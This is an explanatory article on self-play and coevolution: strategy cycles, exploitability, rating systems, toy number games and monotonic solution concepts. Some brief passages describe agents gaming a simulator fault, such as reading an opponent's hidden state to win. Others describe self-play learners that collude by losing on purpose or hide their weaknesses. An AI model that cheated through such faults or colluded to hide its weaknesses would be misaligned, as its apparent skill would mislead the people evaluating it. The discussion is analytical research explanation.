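# Strategy cycles, exploiter agents and failures of progress in competitive self-play

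## What self-play is and how it can go in circles

Self-play trains a program for a competitive game by having it play against its current self or saved earlier versions. The program shifts toward whatever won and repeats the process, often for millions of games. Arthur Samuel trained a checkers program this way in the 1950s. DeepMind's AlphaZero used self-play, without any human games, to surpass the best existing programs at chess, shogi and Go. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists poker and several video games among the method's other successes.

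Self-play is closely related to coevolution, an evolutionary search in which an individual's fitness depends on the other individuals it meets. The two sides often have different roles, like predators and prey, or programs that set problems and programs that solve them. Coevolution works on a population of competing strategies, while the simplest self-play keeps only the latest strategy.

Both methods are attractive because the opponent improves along with the learner. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that a learner facing a much weaker opponent wins nearly every game whatever it does, so small changes in its play don't affect the results and training stalls. An evenly matched opponent keeps the results informative. But self-play also rests on the assumption that a version which beats the last one beats all the earlier ones.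 In some games this is false, and training can keep returning to where it began, even though each new version beats the one before.

### Strategies, best responses and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Chess is one, if a win counts +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A pure strategy is a complete plan with no randomness in it. For chess it would fix a move for every position that could arise, so a whole trained program can count as a single strategy. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to pure ones. A payoff matrix has a row for each strategy and a column for each strategy it might face, and each entry gives the row player's average result. For rock-paper-scissors the matrix is small:

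| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best response to rock. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player and possibly mixed, from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the equilibrium of this game, both players choose each of the three moves with probability one third.

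The value of a game is the best average result a player can guarantee. It is zero when both players have the same options and payoffs, as in rock-paper-scissors. A strategy's exploitability is how much more than that value a best response wins against it on average. Someone who always throws rock has exploitability 1, because paper wins every time. Someone who throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has exploitability 0.25, because paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. Someone who throws all three equally often has exploitability 0, because any reply wins, loses and draws equally often.

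### An agent that always beats its last self

Suppose an agent starts with rock and in each round of training learns the best response to its latest version. Version 2 plays paper, version 3 scissors, and version 4 rock again. Each version beats the previous one with the maximum payoff of +1. After 3,000 rounds, the agent has won all 3,000 matches against its immediate predecessors, but its exploitability is still 1. A match against an older version would reveal the problem, since version 3 loses to version 1 and version 4 only draws with it.

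In a nontransitive (or intransitive) cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training an agent against its latest version works in transitive games but can go in circles in nontransitive ones. The problem extends beyond children's games. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, groups StarCraft with rock-paper-scissors as games with no single best strategy.

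The agent never reaches the solution itself, but a player who picked one of its 3,000 past versions at random would throw rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, with exploitability 0. Methods such as fictitious play, double oracle and policy-space response oracles build on this by training against mixtures of the strategies found so far.

### What a single rating leaves out

Most competitive games track progress with one number per player. In the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, a player rated r₁ beats a player rated r₂ with predicted probability 1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400)), so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more the less likely the win was.

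A rating system that gives each player a single number ranks the players in order, so it cannot represent a cycle. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, point out that rock, paper and scissors all get the same Elo rating. The predicted chance of winning is then one half in every match, although paper always beats rock. They also examined a cycle among real Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network (which estimates who is winning) beat a version with a policy network (which proposes moves) in 70% of games. The policy version beat another program, Zen, in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo ratings fitted to these three programs and five others gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended rating with two extra numbers per program gave the right favourite in all three.

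Elo ratings can even rise steadily while self-play goes in circles. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that when results don't fit Elo's assumptions, the final ratings depend on who plays whom. Their proof uses players linked in a chain of matches, where the rating gap between the two ends is the sum of the gaps between neighbours. A training run that rates each version only against the one before produces such a chain. In a noisy rock-paper-scissors where the favoured throw wins 75% of the time, if each new version plays the throw favoured against the last one, it gains about 191 points on its predecessor. Version 31 is then rated some 5,700 points above version 1, even though both play rock.

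Still, Elo does better in practice than this suggests. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested eight collections of real results, from chess and tennis to human votes between chatbots, and all eight departed from Elo's model. Yet in six of them, including chess, Go and StarCraft, Elo or a close variant predicted the next result better than ratings that can represent cycles. They attribute this to sparse data. The Go records covered 426,000 players with about 60 games each, too few to estimate many numbers per player reliably. With 27 Hearthstone competitors and over 4,600 games each, the ratings that use more numbers per player did better. Training runs are closer to the Hearthstone case, because whoever runs them can play any two saved versions against each other as often as they like.

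### Splitting a game into strength and cycles

A full payoff matrix lets us measure the cyclic part of a game directly. Balduzzi and colleagues proved in 2019 that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. In a transitive game, in the strict sense used here, each agent has a rating, and the payoff between two agents is exactly the difference between their ratings. In a cyclic game, each agent's payoffs average to zero over the population, so its losses cancel its wins.

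Each agent's rating is the average of its row in the payoff matrix, including the 0 against itself. The differences between ratings form the transitive part of the payoffs, and the remainder is the cyclic part. If A beats B by 0.6 (80% wins minus 20% losses), B beats C by 0.6, and A and C draw, the ratings are 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C.

| Match | Payoff | Difference of ratings | Remainder |
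|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B against C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C against A | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The remainder is a rock-paper-scissors game in which each win is by 0.4. Based on ratings alone, A should beat C by 0.4, but the cycle favours C by the same amount, so they draw. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, every row averages zero, so the remainder is the whole game.

A cyclic remainder does not necessarily mean that the game contains a cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes three-player games in which the players have a clear order but Elo can still rank them wrongly. In one such game, player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 2 therefore has the highest average win rate and gets the top rating, even though player 1 has the edge over both opponents. The split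 leaves a cyclic remainder of 0.3, although the game has no cycle. The remainder measures how far the results differ from what subtracting one player's rating from another's would predict, and a cycle is only one possible cause of that difference.

Row averages also depend on who is in the population. Adding a second copy of rock to rock-paper-scissors raises paper's average to 0.25 and lowers scissors' to −0.25, though no strategy has improved. This matters for self-play, which tends to fill a population with near-copies. As a remedy, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018 to weight opponents by the Nash equilibrium that spreads its probability most evenly. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) works through the duplicated-rock case, where those weights keep every rating at zero.

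### The disc game

A learner in rock-paper-scissors jumps between three strategies, but neural networks change in small steps, so it helps to have a cyclic game that allows small steps. The standard example is the disc game of Balduzzi and colleagues. Agents are points in a disc, here of radius 1, and agent v = (v₁, v₂) scores v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ against agent w. This score is the product of the two agents' distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from v anticlockwise to w. Each agent therefore beats everyone in the half of the disc anticlockwise from it and loses by matching amounts to everyone in the other half. Its average score over the whole disc is zero, which makes the game purely cyclic. Three agents spaced evenly around the rim play rock-paper-scissors, with a payoff of about 0.87 for each win.

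The centre draws with every agent and is the equilibrium. Any other agent's exploitability equals its distance from the centre, and its best response is on the rim, a quarter-turn clockwise. An agent that jumps to the best response each time cycles through four points on the rim. If it instead takes small steps in the direction of fastest improvement against its current self, it moves at right angles to the line from the centre, so each step carries it around the centre and very slightly outward. It beats its predecessor every time, but it spirals out to the rim and its exploitability rises to 1, even if it started close to the centre and was nearly unexploitable.

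An observer could easily miss a cycle. Bertrand and colleagues showed that a set of disc-game agents forms a full cycle if the shape they span encloses the centre, and a perfectly transitive order if it lies to one side. Versions saved before the half-way point of a lap would therefore look like steady progress, with each one beating all the earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues point out more generally that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has seen yet.

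### What would count as progress

So researchers have to look beyond a training run's recent matches to judge its progress. They can check whether the agent's exploitability falls as training goes on and whether its results improve against opponents that played no part in training. If only the agent's score against recent opponents improves, the run may well be going in circles.

Exploitability is the harder of the two to measure. Computing it exactly requires searching the whole game tree, which is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, with about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go, with about 10^170. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) instead estimates it by freezing the agent and training a new opponent solely to beat it. In games small enough to check the answer, the trained opponent usually found more than 90% of the true figure.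 One of the paper's comparisons shows that head-to-head scores can understate exploitability. In Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, a learned agent lost 0.72 points a game to a near-equilibrium program, but a true best response takes about 2.4 points a game from the same agent, slightly more than it takes from a player who acts at random.

The method gives a lower bound on exploitability, since a failed attack may only mean that the attacker trained too little. Exploitability alone is also a coarse measure in games like chess. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also considering how much training an attacker needs.

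An agent with low exploitability can still fail to beat a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability has exploitability 0, but its average return against an opponent who always throws rock is also 0. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, therefore score agents on both average return and exploitability. Their agents play the game repeatedly against 43 tournament entries, some of them deliberately weak.

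### Two meanings of "exploit"

The word "exploit" covers two things. One is a weakness in an opponent, like the habit of throwing rock. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) mentions the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. Exploitability measures exploits of this kind, which stop working when the opponent changes.

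The other is a fault in the rules of the game or in the simulator that runs it. For example, a rock-paper-scissors program might read the opponent's throw from the computer's memory before choosing its own. It would beat every opponent that doesn't cheat, and none of them could exploit it. It would therefore top any rating list, and its results in the payoff matrix would look like purely transitive strength. All the measurements above would show progress, but the program would lose all of its skill once someone repaired the simulator.

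Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had to guard against both kinds in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. Their system uses language models to write game-playing search programs. Programs tuned against a fixed opponent can become fitted to its flaws, so the system periodically replaces the benchmark opponent with the reigning champion. In games with hidden information, such as poker, the programs must also guess what they cannot see. Before any match, automatic checks reject a program whose guessing routine looks at the opponent's hidden state.

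## Small abstract models of cycling, disengagement and mediocre stable states

Coevolution's first notable success was in designing sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed series of steps that each compare two items and swap them if they are in the wrong order. In 1990 the shortest known network for lists of 16 items took 60 comparisons. In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) first evolved populations of 65,536 networks and scored each network on how many sample lists it sorted. The best needed 65 comparisons. The populations settled on decent designs that were hard to improve without first making them worse, and most of the sample lists became too easy to separate a good network from a better one. Hillis then evolved the tests as well. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 lists and scored a point for every list its opposing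 network failed to sort. Whenever a flawed design spread, parasites that exposed the flaw tended to spread after it. The best network from these runs needed 61 comparisons.

Researchers later tried coevolution on robots, board games and many other problems, but runs could stall or go in circles, and it was hard to tell when they had. Sorting networks are easier to check. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts every list, so 65,536 tests are enough to measure a 16-item network's true quality. Most games have no such test, so researchers turned to toy problems in which they know every competitor's true quality but the search is given only wins and losses.

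### Three number games

Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack introduced the best-known toy problems, the number games, in 2001. A competitor is a number or a pair of numbers, and higher is better. An ordinary search with direct access to the numbers would solve the problem easily, but in a number game a competitor's fitness is the share of randomly chosen opponents it beats. Cartlidge explains in *Rules of Engagement* (2004) that each of the three games isolates a different way for coevolution to fail. Funes and Pujals give the rules for pairs in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*.

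| Game | Who wins | Failure it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Single-number game | The higher number | Disengagement |
| Sum game | The pair with the higher total | Overspecialisation |
| Intransitive game | The pair that is ahead on whichever number differs least | Cycling |

Even in the single-number game, measured fitness can be a poor guide to true quality. Two populations that both average 20 win about half their games against each other, and so do two populations that both average 90. A graph of win rates would be flat whether both sides had improved a lot or neither had improved.

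Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) traces the name to the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who found in 1973 that species in a group go extinct at a constant rate, although one might expect useful adaptations to build up and protect them. Van Valen proposed that each species' gains are losses for the species around it, which then adapt.

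### When the closest comparison decides

In the intransitive game, two pairs of numbers are compared in the position where they differ less, and the pair with the larger number there wins. So (1,6) beats (4,5), because the second numbers are closer and 6 is more than 5. Similarly, (4,5) beats (2,4), because the second numbers are closer and 5 is more than 4. But (2,4) beats (1,6), because the first numbers are closer and 2 is more than 1. A search that accepts any pair that beats its current one can go from (1,6) to (2,4), then to (4,5), and back to (1,6).

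It doesn't have to, though, because a pair that is higher on both numbers always wins, so winning steps can also raise both numbers. Funes and Pujals analysed a hill-climber that keeps one pair, changes it by a small random step and accepts the new pair if it beats the old one. They proved that the long-run outcome depends on the average of all the winning steps. If that average is zero, the climber wanders at random. Otherwise it moves in the direction of the average at a steady speed, because the drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random scatter grows only with the square root of that number.

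In the intransitive game, the average winning step increases both numbers. If steps are equally likely to land anywhere within a distance of 1, it raises each number by about 0.12, compared with 0.30 in the sum game, which has no cycles. The climber therefore still makes progress despite the cycles, but at about 41% of the speed it would have without them.

The climber does worse in other games of this kind. In a perfectly balanced game, the winning steps cancel out and the climber makes no progress. In a deceptive game, the average winning step leads to pairs that lose to the starting point, so the climber steadily gets worse against its own ancestors. Choosing the best of many random changes solves the problem in the deceptive game but not in the balanced one. Accepting only changes that beat each of the last several versions doesn't solve it in the balanced game either.

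An upper limit on the numbers causes a different problem. Suppose neither number can exceed 10. Nothing beats (10,10), but a climber at (9.9, 9.9) has little room to raise either number and plenty of room to lower one. For example, it can accept (9.2, 9.95), which wins because the second numbers are closer, even though it loses 0.7 on the first number and gains only 0.05 on the second. Funes and Pujals proved that the climber keeps returning to every part of the allowed region and never settles at the optimum.

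### Losing a skill without a cycle

The sum game has no cycles, because the totals put all the pairs in order. But a search can still go from (5,5) to (7,4), (9,3) and (11,2). The totals are 10, 11, 12 and 13, so each pair beats all the earlier ones while the second number falls from 5 to 2. This is a failure if the goal was for both numbers to be high. Cartlidge calls it overspecialisation and gives the example of evolving tennis players whose opponents react slowly. The players might hit harder and harder but lose their accuracy, agility and stamina, which would leave them helpless against a good all-rounder.

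Overspecialisation can look like cycling, because in both cases the competitors lose something they once had. But overspecialisation depends on which opponents are present, and can occur in a game with a clear ranking. Matches against saved versions can expose a cycle but not the decline from (5,5) to (11,2), which only a separate test of the second number would reveal.

In experiments on number games, Bucci and Pollack (2003, *Focusing versus Intransitivity*) found that, contrary to expectations, overspecialisation could trouble coevolution more than intransitivity did. This fits with the hill-climber's steady progress through the intransitive game. It also means that skills can be lost even when there are no cycles.

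### Disengagement and how to prevent it

Disengagement happens when one side beats every opponent on the other, so results no longer separate good competitors from bad ones. Cartlidge produced it in the single-number game with two populations of 25, hosts and parasites. Each individual was a string of 100 bits, all zeros at the start, and its number was the count of ones. Individuals played five random opponents each generation, and those with the most wins were the most likely to reproduce. Each bit had a 3% chance of mutating. Mutated bits became ones 50% of the time in hosts and 75% of the time in parasites, which made it easier for parasites to improve.

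In a typical run both populations climbed to nearly 100 ones between generations 100 and 150. Later every parasite beat every host. Scores were then identical within each population, so selection had no effect and mutations accumulated at random. Hosts drifted to about 50 ones and parasites to about 75, the levels that mutation alone would produce. The parasites' measured fitness was perfect throughout this decline. The longest period of this kind lasted from generation 250 to generation 500, when by chance the parasites stopped beating every host. When Cartlidge raised the level that mutation alone would produce in parasites from 75% to 90% ones, the parasites pulled ahead within 50 generations and the hosts never caught up.

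Hosts that faced newly generated random opponents every generation held steady at about 60 ones. Few of those opponents were close enough to the hosts' level to be informative, but they still provided a weak signal, while disengaged opponents provide none. A long disengagement can therefore leave coevolution worse off than a search with no evolving opponents.

John Cartlidge and Seth Bullock proposed a remedy in *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002). A virus that kills its hosts too quickly has little time to spread, so natural parasites often evolve to be less deadly. In coevolution, by contrast, a parasite usually gains from every extra win. Their method, reduced virulence, rewards parasites most for winning somewhat less often than the best parasite does. If x is a parasite's score divided by the best parasite's score that generation, its fitness is

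f = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

where λ is a setting between 0.5 and 1. Fitness peaks at x = λ. With λ = 1 more wins are always better, as in ordinary coevolution. With lower values, a parasite that wins too much has fewer offspring.

| Parasite's score as a share of the best | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

In Cartlidge's typical runs, setting λ to 0.75 from the start kept the populations engaged throughout, even when the parasites had the 90% advantage. Switching to this setting after the populations had disengaged had no effect, because all the parasites then had equal scores and the formula gave them equal fitness.

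Less virulent parasites also put less pressure on hosts. Cartlidge measured this effect by having a single population play against itself, which kept it engaged whatever the value of λ. After 600 generations, the population averaged 99.1 ones with λ = 1, 94.8 with λ = 0.75 and 75.1 with λ = 0.5. A version that lowered λ only when scores were close together averaged 99.2, and it also prevented most disengagement between separate populations.

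The remedy also worked on sorting networks. Cartlidge evolved 45-comparison networks for lists of 13 items, with 30 runs for each setting. When any network could meet any test, settings of 0.75 and 0.5 gave clearly better networks than ordinary coevolution, particularly in small populations. Ordinary coevolution didn't significantly beat random test lists until the populations reached 100. This result is much less favorable to coevolving tests than Hillis's, although Hillis's populations were hundreds of times larger.

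### Weak arrangements that last

Coevolving populations can also stop improving while both are still winning games. Cartlidge gives the example of two populations of chess programs that take turns to play white. If every program deliberately loses whenever it plays black, each wins half its games without being any good at chess. This is a mediocre stable state, in which play stays weak because neither population puts pressure on the other to improve.

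One such state emerged when Cartlidge tried to cure cycling in a coin-toss game. Parasites toss heads or tails with probabilities that depend on their genes, and a host wins by matching enough of the genes that go with the toss. A host full of heads genes does well only against heads. A generalist can cope with either but is harder to evolve. Cartlidge compared reduced virulence with an older technique called resource sharing, in which all the hosts that beat a given parasite split a single point. Sharing rewards a host for beating opponents that few others can beat, so it keeps the population varied. The typical outcomes were:

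| | Ordinary parasites (λ = 1) | Reduced virulence (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **No sharing** | Hosts keep switching between heads and tails | Hosts become generalists |
| **Sharing** | Half the hosts specialise in heads and half in tails, and they stay that way | Hosts split into specialists, then become generalists |

Sharing alone ended the cycle but led to a mediocre stable state. The hosts won about half their games, the same rate as with ideal play, but each host always lost on half the tosses. The parasites could not improve either, because any parasite that favoured heads or tails was easily beaten by the hosts that specialised in that side. A varied population can therefore still be made up of poor players.

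### Why backgammon seemed to escape

Early self-play programs often kept playing the same kinds of game and never learned to handle anything else. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon was an exception. In the early 1990s, it learned backgammon largely by playing itself and became one of the best players in the world. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, suspected that its success was due more to the game than to Tesauro's learning algorithm. They tested this by replacing the algorithm with one of the simplest methods possible.

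Their program judged positions with a neural network of 3,980 weights, all initially zero. In each round they added random noise to the current champion's weights to make a challenger, and the two played a few games. At first, any challenger that won more than half the games replaced the champion. The players improved quickly and then got worse, because weaker challengers were winning by luck and replacing better champions.

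Pollack and Blair made two main changes. The champion and challenger now played games in pairs, with the same dice rolls but the order of play reversed. A winning challenger now moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards its own instead of replacing the champion. Pollack and Blair also raised the standard for winning from three games out of four to seven out of eight as training went on. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on human experts' preferences. It also won most of its games against its ancestors from rounds 1,000 and 10,000.

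Pollack and Blair also tested whether the evolving opponent mattered, by training new players against a fixed opponent taken from round 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 of the original run. Players learned quickly when they won about half their games and slowly when they nearly always won or nearly always lost. Players that instead faced the current champion kept winning about half their games and ended up stronger than all three other groups.

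To explain why self-play so often fails elsewhere, Pollack and Blair described learning as a game between a teacher, who looks for weaknesses, and a student, who gains by hiding them. In self-play, one program fills both roles. The student can avoid correction by steering for draws or always playing the same style, and the two can even take turns losing on purpose. Pollack and Blair called these arrangements "mediocre stable states". They are Nash equilibria of the learning game, but may be terrible ways to play the actual game.

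Backgammon makes such arrangements hard to sustain because it has no draws and the dice keep pushing play into unfamiliar positions. The outcome also stays uncertain for a long time. Pollack and Blair took positions from their champion's games against itself and played each one out with 200 different dice sequences. While the two sides' pieces could still hit each other, the chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%. A few bad early moves therefore don't decide the game, so it is hard to lose on purpose, and a player can learn something from nearly every position.

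This account is plausible, but it was tested only on backgammon itself. Tesauro, in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, also disputed how well the hill-climber had done. Direct matches against Pubeval showed that Tesauro's 1992 networks were substantially stronger. Tesauro suggested that the hill-climber had found only a linear approximation to good play, which adds up separate features of a position and misses how they interact. If so, its progress stopped because the learning method was weak rather than because champion and challenger colluded, and backgammon may well have kept it out of a mediocre stable state.

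### Testing champions against their ancestors

Because current win rates are a poor measure of progress, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed in 1995 to test individuals against past opponents, using a CIAO ("current individual versus ancestral opponent") plot. After a run with two populations, the champion, or best individual, from each generation of population A plays population B's champion from the same generation and from every earlier one. The results fill a grid in which darker squares mark bigger wins for A. If A has improved steadily, its champions do best against the oldest opponents and the grid shades smoothly from dark to light. If the populations cycle regularly, the grid has diagonal stripes, because A's champions beat recent opponents, lose to somewhat older ones and beat those from a full cycle ago.

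Real plots are rarely so tidy. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 in published papers, and none had regular stripes. Eight showed progress, four were nearly uniform and ten had an irregular patchwork that they call tartan. Some researchers had taken tartan patterns as evidence of cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock tested that reading with rock-paper-scissors, in three experiments that each ran for 256 generations:

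- In the first, a player's genes were simply its probabilities of throwing rock, paper and scissors. The populations cycled about once every 40 generations, and the plot had diagonal stripes, which became clear after some image processing.
- In the second, players were small programs that chose each throw according to the opponent's previous ones. A single mutation could change a program's behaviour completely or not at all. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot was tartan.
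- The third used the same programs but let them reproduce at random, whatever their results. Nothing was driving a cycle, yet the plot was tartan again.

A tartan plot therefore can't distinguish populations that are cycling in response to each other from populations that aren't responding to each other. The first problem calls for a way to break the cycle, and the second for a way to restore selection. Cartlidge and Bullock could tell the two cases apart only by looking at the strategies directly. In the irregular cycle, whenever B's champions came to favour rock, A's champions next came to favour paper, whereas under random reproduction there was no such order.

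Even a plot that shows perfect progress can hide a decline in one ability. If both populations in the sum game went from (5,5) to (11,2), every champion would beat every ancestral opponent, and the plot would not show that the second number was falling. The ancestors come from the same run, so matches against them can't test for skills that the run never rewarded.

### Holding the target still

All of these failures arise because fitness depends on opponents that keep changing. One response is to keep part of the comparison fixed. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) give each population a "marker" individual as a long-term benchmark. A competitor's fitness combines its result against the marker with its average result against a sample of current opponents. The method replaces the marker only when a challenger meets strict conditions, so the benchmark can improve without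 following every swing in the population. Archives apply the same idea on a larger scale by keeping many past competitors.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on rock-paper-scissors and on versions of it with 100 and 1,000 strategies. They measured the final distance from the equilibrium mixture as a KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The most informative comparison is with the same evolutionary search without markers:

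| Number of strategies | With markers | Without markers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.0043 | 0.0122 |
| 1,000 | 0.0108 | 0.0114 |

In the ordinary game, the search without markers ended further from equilibrium than it began, while the search with markers ended closer. With 1,000 strategies, the markers made little difference, closing only about 4% of the initial distance. Fictitious play came closer to equilibrium than the search with markers when there were three strategies, and policy-space response oracles ended about ten times closer when there were 1,000. A stable benchmark can stop a small cycle, but these results give little reason to expect it to do so in a game with very many strategies.

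### From toy problems to real games

A toy model can prove that a mechanism is enough to cause a failure. Cartlidge's populations disengaged just because they differed in how easily they could improve, so disengagement in a complicated game doesn't need a subtler explanation. But Cartlidge chose the size of that difference, just as Watson and Pollack chose a rule that produces cycles. How often the failures occurred in these experiments is therefore not evidence of how often they occur elsewhere.

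Two theoretical results partly close the gap. Bucci and Pollack proved that a large class of coevolution problems can be rewritten as number games, with as many numbers per competitor as the problem requires, so what happens in number games can happen in all of those problems. But the proof doesn't show how a real learner's small changes would affect its numbers, and the hill-climber's outcome depended on that. Funes and Pujals note that a perfectly balanced game has probability zero among all possible games of the kind they studied. This offers little reassurance, because people invent games rather than drawing them at random, and they made rock-paper-scissors perfectly balanced.

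Cycles also occur in nature. Cartlidge and Bullock describe the side-blotched lizard, whose males come in three types. Orange-throated males overpower blue-throated ones, yellow-throated males sneak matings with the orange males' females, and blue-throated males guard their mates against the yellow ones. Over six years, biologists saw the numbers of each type rise and fall in turn. They could establish the cycle only by measuring how each type fared against the others, which is also the only way to establish a cycle among strategies in Go or StarCraft.

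## Theorems on when coevolution can guarantee progress

In coevolution a candidate has a separate score against every opponent, rather than the single score it would have in ordinary optimisation. Even a complete table of results therefore can't determine which strategy is best without a decision about how to combine the scores. A solution concept is the rule that defines which strategies, or sets of strategies, count as solving the problem. *Coevolutionary Principles* (Popovici, Bucci and colleagues, 2012) divides the subject into ends (what an algorithm should find) and means (how it should find it). Any theorem about progress has to specify the end first, because the same change can be an improvement under one solution concept and a setback under another.

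### Five meanings of "best"

Suppose four programs get these scores out of 10 on three tests, where a test could be a fixed problem or an opponent:

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.3 | 3 |

Service (2008), in *Co-optimization*, defines the main solution concepts formally. They give five different answers here:

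| Solution concept | What counts as a solution | Solution here |
|---|---|---|
| Best average score | A candidate with the highest expected score on a randomly chosen test | A |
| Best worst case | A candidate whose lowest score is the highest | B |
| Simultaneous success on all tests | A candidate that no other candidate outscores on any test | None |
| Pareto-optimal set | Every candidate that no other candidate dominates | A, B and C |
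| Nash equilibrium | A mixture of candidates and a mixture of tests, where neither side gains by changing alone | A and C half the time each, against test 3 half the time |

One candidate dominates another if it scores at least as well on every test and better on at least one. B dominates D, but nothing dominates C, which is the only program that does well on test 3. The Pareto-optimal set therefore keeps specialists that ranking by average score would discard. But the set may not narrow the choice much. In rock-paper-scissors it contains all three throws, as the slide *Solution as Set of Maximal Candidates* shows. The Nash equilibrium leaves out B, because choosing between A and C by coin toss averages 5 on every test, while B scores only 4 on each.

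The appropriate solution concept depends on how the winner will be used. The average suits a program that will meet random opponents, while the worst case or the equilibrium suits one whose opponents will study it first. Service notes a suggestion that many of coevolution's familiar failures come from algorithms that implement a different concept from the one their designers wanted. The slide from (5,5) to (11,2) in the sum game is an example, if the designer wanted both numbers to be high.

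### When a discarded solution can come back

Ficici (2005), in *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, considered an algorithm that stores every strategy it finds and periodically reports the best solution so far. Ficici showed that whether these reports keep improving depends on the solution concept. Under a monotonic concept, new information never makes the algorithm replace its solution with a worse one. In particular, a solution that the evidence has ruled out never returns. Ficici proved that Nash equilibrium is monotonic and that the best average score, the concept behind conventional coevolution, is not.

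The average can rank strategies wrongly when the search has not yet found all the tests. Suppose X beats only tests a and b, while Y beats only c, d and e. Y has the higher average until the search finds two more tests, f and g, that only X beats.

| Tests found so far | X's wins | Y's wins | Reported solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 1 | X |
| a to e | 2 | 3 | Y |
| a to g | 4 | 3 | X |

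The algorithm has lost no information and made no counting errors, but it is back where it started, and further tests could bring Y back too. If the tests were a random sample from a fixed collection, the averages would eventually settle. But coevolving tests are rewarded for defeating the current solution, so while X is in front, the search favours tests that X fails, and Y will pass some of them.

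Choosing the candidate with the highest worst score isn't monotonic either. Suppose X scores 3 on the first test and Y scores 2, so X is the solution. On a second test X scores 1 and Y scores 2, so Y now has the higher worst score and replaces X. On a third test X scores 1 and Y scores 0, so X is the solution again.

The proof for Nash equilibrium in a symmetric zero-sum game is short. A mixture is an equilibrium among the strategies found so far if none of them beats it on average. If the search then finds a strategy s that does beat it, the algorithm drops the mixture and keeps s. Because s is never discarded, the old mixture can't be an equilibrium again, however many strategies the search finds afterwards. In rock-paper-scissors, the reported solution might go from rock to paper and then, once the search finds scissors, to the equal mixture. Rock alone can't come back, because the algorithm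 still has paper. The same argument fails for solutions chosen by average score, because later tests can always outweigh earlier ones.

The same reasoning applies to simultaneous success on all tests, because a candidate is permanently excluded once a rival outscores it on any test. A single candidate can leave the Pareto-optimal set and later return to it. For example, if a new test gave D a 10 and B a 0, B would no longer dominate D. But once the set has changed, the same set can't recur unless some candidates had identical results on all the tests found by then.

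When candidates and tests are separate populations, the proof guarantees only that the pair of mixtures never repeats. In the worst-case example, the successive equilibria are X against the first test, Y against the second and X against the third, so candidate X recurs even though no pair does.

### What monotonic progress does not promise

A new solution can be more exploitable than the one it replaces, even under a monotonic concept. Suppose P's worst loss in the whole game is by 0.1, to Q, while Q loses by 1 to R. An algorithm that has found only P and Q must report Q, so the exploitability of its solution rises from 0.1 to 1 and stays there until the search finds R. Monotonicity describes how the algorithm uses what it has found and doesn't guarantee that the search will ever find the tests that matter.

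It also doesn't limit how long the search takes. A strategy with 100 yes-or-no decisions has about 10^30 versions, and a search could pass through an enormous number of them without repeating one.

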